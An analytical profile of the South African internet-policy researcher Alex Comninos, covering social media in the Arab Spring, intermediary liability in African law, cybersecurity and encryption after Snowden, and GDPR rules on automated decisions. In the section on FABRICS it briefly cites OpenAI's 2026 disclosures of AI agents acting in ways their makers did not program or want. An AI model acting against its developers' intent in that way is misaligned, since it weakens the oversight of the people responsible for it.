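# Alex Comninos on AI, Human Rights and Internet Policy in Africa

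## His career and his study of social media in the Arab Spring, 2008 to 2012

Alex Comninos is a South African researcher on internet policy. Since 2008 he has worked with African and international organisations on social media, the legal duties of internet companies, cybersecurity and, later, artificial intelligence. He wrote about these subjects in turn, so his papers help readers follow how worries about the internet in Africa moved from access and protest to decisions made by software.

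According to Research ICT Africa's biography of him, Comninos has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Cape Town and first worked at the organisation in 2008 and 2009, as a researcher and network coordinator. In 2011 he was a doctoral candidate in geography at Justus Liebig University Giessen in Germany. He has also consulted for the World Bank, among others, and served as South Africa analyst for *Freedom on the Net*, the internet survey of the American organisation Freedom House. He then returned to Research ICT Africa to study how ready African countries are to benefit from AI. The biography is undated, but *Contact Tracing in South Africa* (2020), a pandemic policy brief he wrote for the organisation with Johnson and Gillwald, suggests that he had returned by 2020. His current post is unclear.

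Research ICT Africa is a digital policy and regulation think-tank based in South Africa, according to *Alison Gillwald*, a profile of its executive director by the Internet Governance Forum. Comninos is a member of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups that campaigns for internet access and online rights. APC and the Dutch development organisation Hivos published the 2011 edition of Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a yearbook of reports on the internet and society. APC still listed a special edition among its publications in 2024.

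Comninos shares APC's human rights-based approach, which means judging a technology or policy by its effect on people's recognised rights and giving those people a say in it. Under this approach, a government that blocks a website has to answer for the loss of free expression, even if its security reasons are good, and the users who lose access should be part of the discussion along with the ministry and the telephone company.

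### The label "Twitter revolution"

In early 2011, protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and commentators called the uprisings "Twitter revolutions" or "Facebook revolutions". Comninos (2011) rejected these labels in *Twitter revolutions and cyber crackdowns*, which APC published that June. He wrote about user-generated content, meaning the text, images, video and sound that ordinary users create and post online. GISWatch published a shorter version, *E-revolutions and cyber crackdowns*, later that year.

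Comninos attributes the uprisings to decades of repression, political and economic marginalisation, decaying state institutions and soaring food prices. Popular feeling, grassroots organising and the loyalty of the security forces decided the outcome on the streets. Before the Arab Spring, text messages had helped bring out the crowds that removed President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines in 2001, and commentators had called the 2009 protests in Moldova and Iran "Twitter revolutions".

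In 2009 Tunisia had 34.1 internet users per 100 inhabitants and Egypt had 24.3. Tunisia had 16 Facebook users per 100 inhabitants and Egypt had 7. People online tended to live in cities, read well and earn more, so Comninos warns against assuming that their posts represent the demonstrators' views. He finds no necessary correlation between internet access and unrest across the region. Of the four countries he names as the heaviest users of Facebook (the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Lebanon), only Bahrain had significant protests.

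The pattern is clearer in the table, which sets Comninos's figures beside the outcomes that two communication scholars, Howard and Hussain (2013), recorded for the same countries in *Democracy's Fourth Wave?*.

| Country | Internet users per 100 (2009) | Facebook users per 100 | Outcome by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 34.1 | 16 | Regime collapse |
| Egypt | 24.3 | 7 | Regime collapse |
| Libya | 5.5 | 3 | Regime collapse after civil war |
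| Yemen | 10.0 | under 1 | Regime collapse |
| Bahrain | 53.0 | 29 | Major protests, suppressed |
| Qatar | 40.0 | 24 | No significant protests |
| United Arab Emirates | 75.0 | 36 | Five activists arrested, then pardoned |

The rulers of Libya and Yemen fell although hardly anyone there was on Facebook, while the best-connected country in the table had no revolt. Wide access was therefore neither necessary for revolt nor enough to produce it. Social media may still have made a difference inside Egypt or Tunisia, and national averages are a misleading guide to whether it did. Egypt's 7 per 100 amounted to 5.65 million people, more Facebook users than in any other country for which Comninos has figures. Howard and Hussain describe internet users in such countries as younger, more urban, better educated and among the most politically active, and therefore significant despite their small share.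 An online minority can start a movement if they then recruit their neighbours. Comninos describes a similar process, in which social media gave the protests their initial momentum and protesters then drew in others face to face.

Howard and Hussain give digital media more weight than Comninos does, but they object equally to pundits who say it "caused" the Arab Spring and to those who dismiss the possibility. They look for combinations of conditions that together explain an outcome. Their account of Tunisia begins with Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor who set himself on fire on 17 December 2010 after repeated mistreatment by officials. State media ignored him, but networks of family and friends learned through blogs and text messages that others shared their anger. Howard and Hussain see this discovery as a large part of why protest spread. They suggest that the mix of causes may vary by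 country, with digital media as the one consistent component.

Comninos stops short of that, calling user-generated content important but "not necessarily" decisive. His evidence was weaker, since he worked from press reports, activists' blogs and published statistics within months of the events, whereas Howard and Hussain's team did fieldwork in Tunis, Cairo and other cities. Yet their own classification gives Libya and Yemen only a small "wired civil society", and Yemen had just 35 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, so the consistent component looks weak in two of the four countries where the regime fell. Comninos's caution is still reasonable, though low access in Tunisia and Egypt is the weakest of his reasons for it.

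### Governments on the same platforms

An advertising campaign by the International Society for Human Rights showed dictators leaping onto furniture to escape a computer mouse. Comninos argues that, for balance, the campaign also needed a picture of boots crushing the mouse, and he uses examples from several countries to show why.

In Sudan, the government monitored the Facebook groups that announced protests, and many would-be demonstrators arrived to find police waiting to arrest them. Government agents and supporters reportedly also joined the groups to spread propaganda and spy on members. The Tunisian state stole usernames and passwords by inserting scripts into Facebook, Twitter, Gmail and Yahoo pages as they were sent to users. In Azerbaijan, which is outside the region, police arrested Jabbar Savalan, a 20-year-old opposition activist, on 5 February 2011 and charged him with possessing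 narcotics. His lawyer and supporters said he was really arrested for using Facebook to call for Egypt-style protests, and Amnesty International called the charge a pretext.

Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt used the bluntest method, cutting almost all internet access from the night of 27 January until 2 February, except for a provider that served the stock exchange. (Both versions of the paper put the start in April, an obvious slip.) Hours after service came back, security forces were arresting bloggers and people who had publicised the protests on Facebook and Twitter. According to Comninos, many in Tahrir Square then decided to stay until Mubarak fell, partly because they had left traces online and expected to be arrested at home. He concludes that a crackdown can strengthen a revolt. This is plausible, but his evidence is posts by people in the square, a kind of source he tells readers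 elsewhere in the paper to treat with suspicion.

The later version includes a detail that supports his argument better than anything in the first. Before 25 January, Egyptian organisers circulated a plan by email and photocopy, with instructions to keep it off Twitter and Facebook because the interior ministry monitored both sites. At least some organisers, then, already considered the platforms unsafe for sensitive plans.

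GISWatch also includes cases from two democracies. After unrest in Britain in 2011, the government asked the maker of the BlackBerry for encryption keys so that it could read messages, and summoned Twitter and Facebook to discuss restrictions during disorder. In San Francisco, the public transport authority shut off mobile service in its stations ahead of a protest over a killing by its police. These measures were milder than a national blackout, but they are evidence that interference with communications is not limited to dictatorships. Comninos also cautioned that freedom to create and share content would not necessarily prevail in Tunisia and Egypt. Egypt's army seized power in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

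### Removed pages, false voices and anonymity

Companies as well as states could silence activists. The Facebook page "We are all Khaled Said", named after a young Egyptian whom police had beaten to death, opened in June 2010. Facebook soon closed it because its creator used the name El Shaheed instead of a real one. The page was later among those that called the protest of 25 January 2011. In April 2011 student protesters at University College London said that Facebook had deleted more than 50 activist profiles in twelve hours. The company replied that profiles were for individuals and that organisations had to use pages. It also removed a page calling for a third Palestinian intifada after users reported it as hate speech, and many Palestinians asked why pages for "days of rage" against Arab governments could stay.

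Comninos is concerned that the platform has final control over content that a movement may depend on, whatever its reasons for using that control. He does not allege a political motive. He acknowledges that Facebook and Twitter had mostly left the region's protest pages alone, and that the ban on false names was stated publicly in the terms of service.

He is equally uneasy about content that stays online. Rumours spread quickly where nobody moderates, and readers have to check claims themselves. GISWatch adds the case of a celebrated "lesbian Syrian blogger" who turned out to be a married American man. The hoax hurt the protesters because it lent support to the Syrian government's claims of foreign meddling.

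Comninos was more worried about organised deception. A sockpuppet is a false online identity used to deceive a community, and astroturfing is the use of many sockpuppets to fake a grassroots movement. The hacker collective Anonymous had broken into the email of the American security company HBGary and claimed to have found evidence of software, allegedly commissioned by the US Air Force, for running groups of invented people. Each invented person would have profiles on several platforms, post in keeping with a supposed age, gender and culture, and befriend real users in order to watch them. Comninos wrote in June 2011 that the possible existence of such a tool raised concerns about a "nexus" of user-generated content, astroturfing and artificial intelligence. This is an early appearance of AI in his work, but it is only one sentence, based on claims by hackers who had a grudge against the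 company. He qualified the claims with "possible" and "allegedly", but he also repeated, without evidence, a journalist's speculation that someone had used the software to entrap activists in Azerbaijan. The GISWatch version keeps the warning about fake accounts but omits the mention of AI.

Because of these dangers, he advises activists to keep copies of their material on other sites, learn each platform's privacy settings and terms, and find out which country's law governs it, since the US Justice Department had already demanded data from Twitter on WikiLeaks supporters. He also advises them to connect through HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and so guards against the kind of password theft seen in Tunisia, and to hide their location with tools such as Tor. He recommends networks that users can host themselves, such as Diaspora, though in the later version he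 concedes that small platforms may have less to spend on security. He is technically imprecise in treating HTTPS as a form of end-to-end encryption, because it protects a message only as far as the company's servers, where the company can read it and a government can demand it.

Comninos sees a conflict between trust and safety in activists' choice of names. He writes that anonymity is "not ideal for activism", because supporters cannot tell an anonymous organiser from a sockpuppet, but using a real name under a repressive government can lead to prison. He leaves the choice to the activist and warns that a list of real-life friends, one photograph or an accidental location tag can expose a false name. In the later version he defended anonymity more firmly, writing that it neither could nor should disappear, in response to a former Facebook marketing director who wanted it gone. The Khaled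 Said page suggests that the conflict is less severe than he feared. Its creator used an invented name and people still responded to the page's call, presumably because they could judge it by what it had published over several months.

### Who answers for what users post

The deleted pages raised the legal question of what pushes a company to remove content, which Comninos took up the following year. Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of internet providers and platforms for what their users post or send. In 2012 APC commissioned baseline studies of it in several African countries. Comninos wrote the overview, *The liability of internet intermediaries in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda* (2012). His companion paper, *Intermediary liability in South Africa* (2012), covers his own country in detail.

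Comninos argues that complainants and governments go after an intermediary first because it is easier to identify than an anonymous user and has more money to pay damages. If a court can punish it for a stranger's post, its safest course is to delete anything doubtful. A private company then decides what is lawful without giving the author a hearing. A government can also use this pressure to censor while avoiding the blame that a visible filter would bring. As a remedy, Comninos supports "safe harbour", a rule that protects an intermediary as long as it does not initiate or alter the content and responds to proper notices and court orders.

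Of the four countries, only South Africa and Uganda had such a rule. Kenya had let a bill lapse, and Nigeria was still debating one for copyright. Kenya's regulator, mindful of the violence after the 2007 election, told mobile operators to vet every bulk political text message ahead of the March 2013 election and decide within 18 hours whether to send it. Comninos objected that this made telephone companies into censors, who might be overzealous or serve their own interests. But he found little evidence that any of the four governments was using liability as a coherent censorship strategy.

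South Africa's protection had large gaps. Parliament enacted it in 2002, but it covered only members of an industry body that the minister had recognised, and no minister recognised one until May 2009. That body, the Internet Service Providers' Association, had about 160 members. Cybercafes, news sites and individual bloggers with a comment section were mostly not covered. Anyone could send a takedown notice, and a provider that refused one might have to defend its decision in court. Comninos thought people could use this process to remove lawful criticism.

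Two years later he told APCNews that the law still did not require anyone to notify the author of a removed post, and that non-members were still unprotected. Andrew Rens, a researcher interviewed with him, disputed part of this. He pointed out that no South African court had ever held an internet provider liable, and that the constitutional right to free expression might rule such liability out. He added that providers could form and register their own association. If Rens is right, the lack of a safe harbour put small operators at less risk than Comninos supposed, although a blogger who receives a lawyer's letter may still delete the post without knowing whether they are liable.

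Google helped to fund the research, as it did APC's follow-up on good practice, *Internet intermediary liability* (Zingales, 2013). Google is an intermediary and benefits from safe harbour, so the funding is a reason to read the recommendations with care, though several of them go beyond what a platform would ask for. Comninos wanted authors to be able to contest removals of their content. He called disconnecting repeat copyright infringers a human rights dilemma, because people who lose internet access can also lose other rights, such as free expression. He did not rule the penalty out, but wanted any such policy to fit the offence, weigh users' rights against copyright, and take account of cybercafes and small businesses. He also wanted users and civil society to take part in negotiations with government and industry, which applies the human rights-based approach to lawmaking. The overview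 is still used as a reference. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, lists it in its guide to Nigerian law. Media Defence's *Intermediary Liability*, a training text on free expression, cites it for the definition of the term, which Comninos had quoted from an American organisation.

The harder objection is that intermediaries with strong protection have less reason to help people harmed by online content. Comninos replied in the interview that takedown procedures also let citizens defend their own rights. But when asked why companies had responded so poorly to online violence against women in South Africa, he said one big obstacle was that the intermediaries were not South African and were not subject to South African law. This also limits his own proposals, because better laws in South Africa or Kenya would do little to change how Facebook, YouTube or Twitter treated an African user's page.

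## Cybersecurity, encryption and human rights, 2013 to 2019

After studying what the law requires internet companies to remove, Comninos turned to what governments do in the name of security. He wrote a paper on the subject by himself in 2013, co-wrote a chapter in 2014, and was lead researcher for a 2019 report that a colleague wrote. Throughout this work, he worries that states can use the word "cybersecurity" to take over questions that users, engineers and parliaments should help to settle.

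### How an issue becomes a security threat

Cybersecurity, in its narrow sense, means protecting digital information, and the networks that store and carry it, so that outsiders cannot read the information, change it or block access to it. By 2013 officials were using the word much more broadly. Comninos (2013), in *A cyber security agenda for civil society*, quotes a definition from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that covers the "cyber environment" and the assets of organisations and users. He objects that the more the term covers, the more issues are treated as matters for the military and the intelligence services.

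He explains the danger using the idea of securitisation, which he takes from the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat so grave that it justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. For this to succeed, someone must present the issue as a threat, the state must take emergency action, and relations must change among those who normally deal with it. A significant audience, such as parliament or the public, must also accept the claim.

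Suppose a regulator has been discussing online fraud with banks, internet providers and consumer groups. If ministers persuade parliament that fraud endangers the nation, the intelligence service may take over, start monitoring traffic and stop inviting the consumer groups. Comninos is most concerned that the people harmed by fraud would then lose their say in the response, even though the fraud itself had not changed.

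He finds a precedent in a dispute from around the end of the Cold War, when "narrowers" wanted to confine the idea of security to military matters and the safety of the state. "Wideners" wanted to add the economy, the environment, food and culture, and a related effort to "deepen" the idea put people rather than states at its centre. The wideners largely prevailed. Comninos argues that the concept nevertheless stayed "in the hands of the state", so each new subject gave governments another excuse for surveillance or force. He draws here on the political scientist Annette Seegers, who had studied security policy in democratic South Africa. He still wants individual users' safety at the centre of policy and sees that a wider debate lets more groups take part, so he does not side entirely with the narrowers.

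His best evidence that loose definitions of cybersecurity give governments power is the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill then before the US Congress. It would have given companies broad immunity for passing users' private communications to government agencies, as long as they had collected the information for a "cybersecurity purpose". His Russian example is less convincing, because Russia justified its register of banned websites as a way to protect children, and a narrower definition of cybersecurity would hardly have stopped it.

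Comninos adds that frightening stories spread easily because investigators often cannot tell who carried out an attack, or whether there was one. President Barack Obama said that cyber attacks abroad had "plunged entire cities into darkness", without naming a country. The American television programme *60 Minutes* then reported, citing intelligence sources, a series of attacks in Brazil in 2005 and 2007. Brazil's electricity regulator blamed sooty insulators instead. Comninos also cites a diplomatic cable from WikiLeaks, but the headline of the source he gives for it refers to a blackout in 2009, so the cable cannot establish what happened in the earlier years. His demand that officials produce evidence before basing policy on an attack does not depend on the cable.

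In an interview about the paper with Shawna Finnegan of APCNews, Comninos said that the real problem was the source code of everyday software, not terrorism or "hackers on steroids". If he is right, the remedy is usually to fix the code, and programmers are better placed to do that than soldiers. But the claim is too broad. Many fraudsters trick people into giving up their passwords, which requires no fault in the code. Hostile states are also part of the problem. Comninos himself describes Stuxnet, a virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and was allegedly created by the United States and Israel.

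### Zero-days and forever-days

The following year, Comninos and Gareth Seneque, a Unix architect, based a policy on this diagnosis. They wrote *Cyber security, civil society and vulnerability in an age of communications surveillance*, a chapter in the 2014 GISWatch yearbook, to shift the debate from threats to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an error or weakness in software that an attacker can use to read, change or block information. Focusing on vulnerabilities would limit the scope of cybersecurity, because people can check whether a flaw exists, whether there is a fix and who has installed it.

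A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, often because the developer does not know about it and so has had zero days to repair it. Users can do little to protect themselves. A forever-day is a known vulnerability that stays open, either because nobody has produced a fix or because users have not installed it. Stuxnet used four zero-days, along with well-documented forever-days in Siemens industrial controllers. Factories and power stations keep these controllers for many years and can rarely update them.

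Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was an error in OpenSSL, free software that sets up encrypted connections between websites and browsers. An attacker could use it to steal a website's private keys, then use the keys to read traffic or take over accounts. The error exposed about two-thirds of the web. The programmers had finalised the faulty update an hour before midnight on New Year's Eve 2011, and the flaw went unnoticed for more than two years. In the authors' terms, it was a zero-day until a fix was released, and a forever-day on any server whose owner did not install the fix.

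The case was awkward for Comninos and Seneque, who recommend open source software because anyone can inspect its code for errors. That inspection still needs funding, and they concede that OpenSSL was short of money and staff and that too few outsiders had reviewed it.

Their main example of a forever-day is Windows XP. Microsoft stopped issuing general security updates for it in 2014, when it still ran on over 18% of desktop computers. The British and Dutch governments paid for private updates. Poorer governments and small organisations kept XP because it worked on old machines. The authors urged them to stop using it immediately and consider GNU/Linux, a free system that runs on the same hardware. This was sound security advice, but the authors considered only the savings on licences and equipment, not the cost of retraining staff or replacing Windows-only programs.

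Whether a flaw gets repaired also depends on what the person who finds it does next. Criminals, companies and governments buy undisclosed flaws, known as zero-days, sometimes for more than the software's maker will pay. Comninos and Seneque want finders to tell the developer first and the affected users "at some stage". They support bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, and suggest looking into regulating the market, as long as this does not criminalise honest researchers.

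### Encryption after Snowden

APC published the 2013 paper in May of that year, a month before Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to disclose how the agency and its allies collected communications in bulk. Comninos had already warned that an intelligence agency may protect its own systems while preferring everyone else's to be weak, and the leaked documents gave him much stronger evidence. The NSA has mandates both to secure American networks and to gather intelligence from foreign ones. Under a programme named BULLRUN, it worked to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Comninos and Seneque add that people believed the agency was hoarding knowledge of flaws instead of reporting them. Criminals and other governments can also exploit a weakness that the NSA leaves open.

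The authors trusted companies little more. They quoted Vint Cerf of Google, who said in 2011 that the company could not run its system if everything in it were encrypted, because it would not know which advertisements to show. They recommended that users encrypt as much as they could themselves. Because either correspondent's carelessness can expose a message, they described encryption as a duty to others as well as self-protection.

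Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An agency that taps a cable carrying unencrypted traffic can read thousands of people's messages for little more than it costs to read one person's. When most users encrypt their messages, the agency has to store more data, use more computing power and often break into individual devices. Comninos and Seneque, following the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argue that this expense could push agencies from bulk collection to targeted interception. They do not expect encryption to stop a determined agency from reading a particular person's mail.

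The authors acknowledge that encryption has limits. It does not hide metadata, such as who wrote to whom, which an agency can use to map a person's contacts. They recommend Tor for this, although they mention in a note that researchers had just reported serious flaws in it. Errors in a phone or computer let an attacker read a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. Agencies can weaken encryption standards, and future quantum computers might decrypt stored messages, a danger the authors call "a long-term consideration".

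They do not discuss a tension in the policy. If encryption makes agencies break into devices, agencies need more unrepaired flaws and have more reason to keep them secret. Wider encryption therefore makes the rules on disclosing these flaws more important.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and plan to move their own systems to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are unaffected, by the first half of 2027. The 2014 chapter was right that encryption might not last, but the new danger came from mathematics done with AI rather than from a quantum computer. An NSA advisory, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography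 Advisory* (2026), warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New standards cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, so an activist whose safety depends on messages staying secret for decades has more to fear than the chapter suggested.

The same advisory told the operators of America's national security systems to adopt stronger encryption faster. Comninos and Seneque had written that secure technology would "always" be against an intelligence agency's interests. That was too strong, because an agency is also harmed when rivals can read its country's secrets. The earlier point that agencies protect their own systems is still correct.

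The result is less clear on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and withheld their methods, which is defensible while so many systems still use the old encryption. But no single developer can repair a flaw in mathematics, and users all over the world must replace their systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages that week left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. A bank in Nairobi could follow the advice to upgrade but had no way to check how urgent the upgrade was, while a government with a large spy agency knew more. Comninos and Seneque wanted all affected groups to share such knowledge responsibly, so that nobody could hoard it. Their phrase "at some stage" does not specify how long such a secret should last.

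### Three campaigns and a possible change of mind

In 2019 APC ran a project, funded by the Mozilla Foundation, on how APC members could bring human rights into cybersecurity policy. Comninos was the lead researcher, assisted by Mehar Gujral. Anriette Esterhuysen compiled and wrote up the results in *Putting cybersecurity on the rights track*, with input from three others, so its conclusions are not his alone.

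The researchers surveyed APC members, partners and friends and received 22 responses from 13 countries. Most respondents said cybersecurity decisions in their countries did not involve all the groups affected. They also thought damage to rights came more often from neglect than from a deliberate plan. If so, officials may be open to persuasion, a more hopeful picture than the 2013 paper gives. But the survey cannot establish what governments intend, because it reached only 22 people from one network, most of them in civil society groups.

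The project also included three case studies. In Bangladesh, the group Bytesforall ran workshops on online abuse of women and took the results to policymakers and the government's Cyber Security Helpdesk. The state had paid little attention to such abuse and had not generally treated it as a cybersecurity matter. In Kenya, the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet) objected to a draft cybersecurity bill during public consultations that the constitution requires. In South Korea, the group Jinbonet worked with experts on a bill to take some cybersecurity powers away from the National Intelligence Service. Whether it is better to treat an issue as a security matter depends on the country. Esterhuysen concludes that the Bangladeshi campaigners gained by "securitising" an issue, while the Kenyans fought to keep issues off the security agenda and the Koreans tried to take some off it.

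The 2013 paper had already allowed for this, though it looks like a retreat from that paper's warning. Comninos had concluded that some issues might need to be securitised, others discussed as cybersecurity matters without being securitised, and others taken off the security agenda. He also gave campaigners questions to ask first, such as whether another part of government was already dealing with the problem and whether a security label would strengthen or weaken their own role. The case studies added examples to this scheme and described a success as well as the dangers.

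The Bangladeshi case also fits the word "securitisation" poorly. The campaign's workshops, consultations and helpdesk were ordinary politics, and Esterhuysen describes no emergency measure. By the definition Comninos used in 2013, the campaigners had put abuse on the cybersecurity agenda without securitising it. The campaign is therefore not evidence that emergency powers help women, and Esterhuysen warns that securitised responses can treat women as helpless victims. She writes that the campaign influenced policymakers but names no law or policy that changed, so the clearest gain is official attention.

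### The state's duty to protect

A government can reply that Comninos gives too little weight to victims of crime. Human rights law obliges states to protect life and safety as well as to leave people alone. Police investigating a kidnapping or the sexual abuse of a child may need to read messages, and encryption that prevents mass surveillance can also block a search a judge has approved. Parliament may also have good reason to keep some methods secret, since suspects who knew about them would avoid them.

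Comninos does not deny that states have a role. In 2013 he asked for civilian and parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies, and in 2014 he and Seneque preferred targeted interception to bulk collection. They rejected backdoors for the police because, as the American congresswoman Zoe Lofgren put it, a hacker will eventually exploit them. The 2019 report moves closer to the government's side, quoting the consensus of a 2017 meeting that APC organised with other groups. Participants agreed that nobody should disregard states' responsibility for national security, provided that states understand it to include their citizens' security and rights. They did not accept national security as a reason to make cybersecurity decisions in secret.

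This is a good answer to demands to weaken everyone's encryption, but an incomplete answer to a detective who has a warrant. If the police are not allowed a backdoor, they will sometimes have to break into a suspect's phone through a vulnerability. Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2014 chapter sets out which crimes would justify this, who should authorise it or when the police must report the vulnerability so that it can be fixed.

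### What became of the Kenyan bill

Esterhuysen does not name the bill that KICTANet opposed, but it was probably the one that became the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act. KICTANet's *FYI- ARTICLE 19 Legal Analysis of Kenya Cyber Bill 2017* (2018) shows members of its mailing list sharing advice on that bill in April 2018, a month before the president signed it. It could also have been the separate Cyber Security and Protection Bill, which ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2016) covers.

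The 2018 Act set up a committee that, according to the University of Washington (2025), coordinates cybersecurity across 11 government agencies. In 2025 parliament let this committee order internet providers to block websites without going to court first. The grounds included terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but also unlawful activities in general. Gichigi (2026), in *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*, reports that a judge annulled the power on 2 July 2026 because it let officials censor without adequate safeguards. The power was close to what Comninos had feared in 2013, since it let a security body make decisions about speech that would otherwise have needed a judge.

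Bloggers had meanwhile challenged 26 provisions of the original Act. On 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down two that criminalised publishing false information, calling them "akin to unguided missiles", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026). The judges upheld the rest and rejected the argument that the Act gives the state unchecked powers of surveillance and search, which counts against the more alarming readings of the law.

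In *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya* (2026), the Supreme Court of Kenya gave the Speaker more time on 17 July to appeal against the March judgment. Prosecutors had already filed their own appeal. Both say that the judgment left a gap in the law against harmful conduct online. Kenya will hold a general election in August 2027, and Kambua (2026), in *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*, fears an internet shutdown, although a court has temporarily forbidden one.

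One surviving provision punishes "cyber harassment" with up to ten years in prison. The court found its wording clear, but CPJ says the authorities have used it several times to arrest journalists, and that in February 2026 they charged a reporter over a mistaken WhatsApp message. This bears on the lesson from Bangladesh, because campaigners who ask the state to treat online abuse as a security matter may get an offence that officials can also use against the press.

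## Regulating automated decisions: the 2018 book FABRICS

In his work on takedowns and cybersecurity, Comninos often wrote about decisions that companies or officials made without hearing the people affected. In 2018 he and Martin Konzett, an Austrian software engineer, turned to decisions made by software in *FABRICS*, a short book subtitled *Emerging AI Readiness*. They explained how European law treated such decisions and what engineers could do about them. Konzett's own company published the book. Comninos and Konzett do not say who wrote which part, so its views belong to both.

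They write about automated decision-making, meaning decisions about people made by software, with or without AI, and with little or no human involvement. Their examples include university places, job vacancies, healthcare, insurance premiums and access to government services. A wrong or unfair decision can harm someone's finances, health or freedom, although it attracts less attention than a crash involving a self-driving system. They counted three drivers and one pedestrian killed in such crashes by mid-2018.

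### A tool built and run by people

Comninos and Konzett complain that people talk about AI in extremes. Some share the old Silicon Valley dream that computing will create a better world, while others fear a threat to humanity's survival. Comninos and Konzett believe the truth lies in between and is "perhaps boring": computers do only what people have programmed them to do. An AI system's decisions depend on the rules and data people give it, and on the quality of that data. They therefore see AI "at the moment" as a tool that improves larger systems, not as something autonomous. People design, run and maintain those systems, and blaming a computer achieves little because no court can try or punish it.

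In 2018 the large systems used in areas such as public health and trade mostly advised the people who made decisions. The authors call these people the human layer and see them as gatekeepers. They warn that if employers cut or outsource this layer while AI spreads, dystopian visions "will look like more credible threats". They therefore argue that governments and companies that invest in AI should also invest in people. The book does not dismiss existential risk, but it does not examine how AI might endanger humanity or how to prevent that.

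The claim that software does only what people program it to do was already doubtful in 2018. Programmers write a model's learning procedure, but the training data shapes its behaviour, which nobody writes down in advance. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures of misbehaviour by its AI agents are evidence that trained systems can act in ways their makers did not program or want.

Comninos and Konzett partly allow for this by naming data as well as rules. Their point about responsibility also holds, since a company that cannot fully predict its product still chose to release it. But they can no longer reassure readers by saying that computers follow instructions. Their warning about the human layer becomes more important and harder to act on, because gatekeepers must understand what they approve, and there must be enough of them to check it.

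### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit is a legal effect, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a guide for the advertising trade. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, read the article as a prohibition, so a company could break it even if nobody had objected. Comninos and Konzett report this reading and list three exemptions:

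- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Their list leaves out an important condition. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, as Rijo explains.

Comninos and Konzett then discuss the right to explanation, a person's claim to be told the reasons for an automated decision about them. No article of the GDPR uses that name. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision but is not binding. They derive the right from several duties in the regulation, including the duty to give people meaningful information about the "logic involved". In 2018 lawyers disagreed about how far these duties amounted to such a right.

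Under the strict reading, the right seldom applies, because a person usually has some part in the decision and the effects are often not serious enough. When it does apply, the company only has to disclose general information about how its software profiles people. The broad reading covers more decisions and requires more detail. The book takes this broad reading from the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, who advised companies to meet the strictest standard that any national authority might adopt.

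Comninos and Konzett advise companies to follow the broad reading, mainly because it is in the companies' own interest. The strict reading saves money only if regulators and courts accept it. If they do not, a company may have to pay for the harm and rebuild its systems. Comninos and Konzett add that systems people can understand are easier to audit and improve, and that a good explanation can protect a company when someone wrongly blames its software. They admit the broad reading is harder to put into practice, but do not estimate what either reading would cost.

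### A loan refused on a credit score

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 540, and the bank rejects anyone below 600. A clerk looks at the number and confirms the refusal within seconds, without opening her file.

On the strict reading, the clerk made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. The bank can tell her it uses credit scores and describe in general terms what affects them. The agency can say it only supplied a number. She may never learn that her score was low because of someone else's unpaid phone bill.

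On the broad reading, the clerk's approval does not matter, because the clerk did not assess the case. The refusal is also serious enough, since the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank therefore needs an exemption. If it relies on the contract exemption, it must offer her a review by someone who can change the result, and tell her how it used her data. She can then show that the bill is not hers.

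Even in 2018, the strict reading was a risky defence in a case like this. Under the Working Party's guidelines, which the book cites, human involvement had to be meaningful and "not a token review". But guidelines do not bind the courts, which had not yet decided the matter.

### How the advice has held up

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender had refused credit to a consumer based on a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked the agency how it had calculated the score.

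The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could go unprotected, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency.

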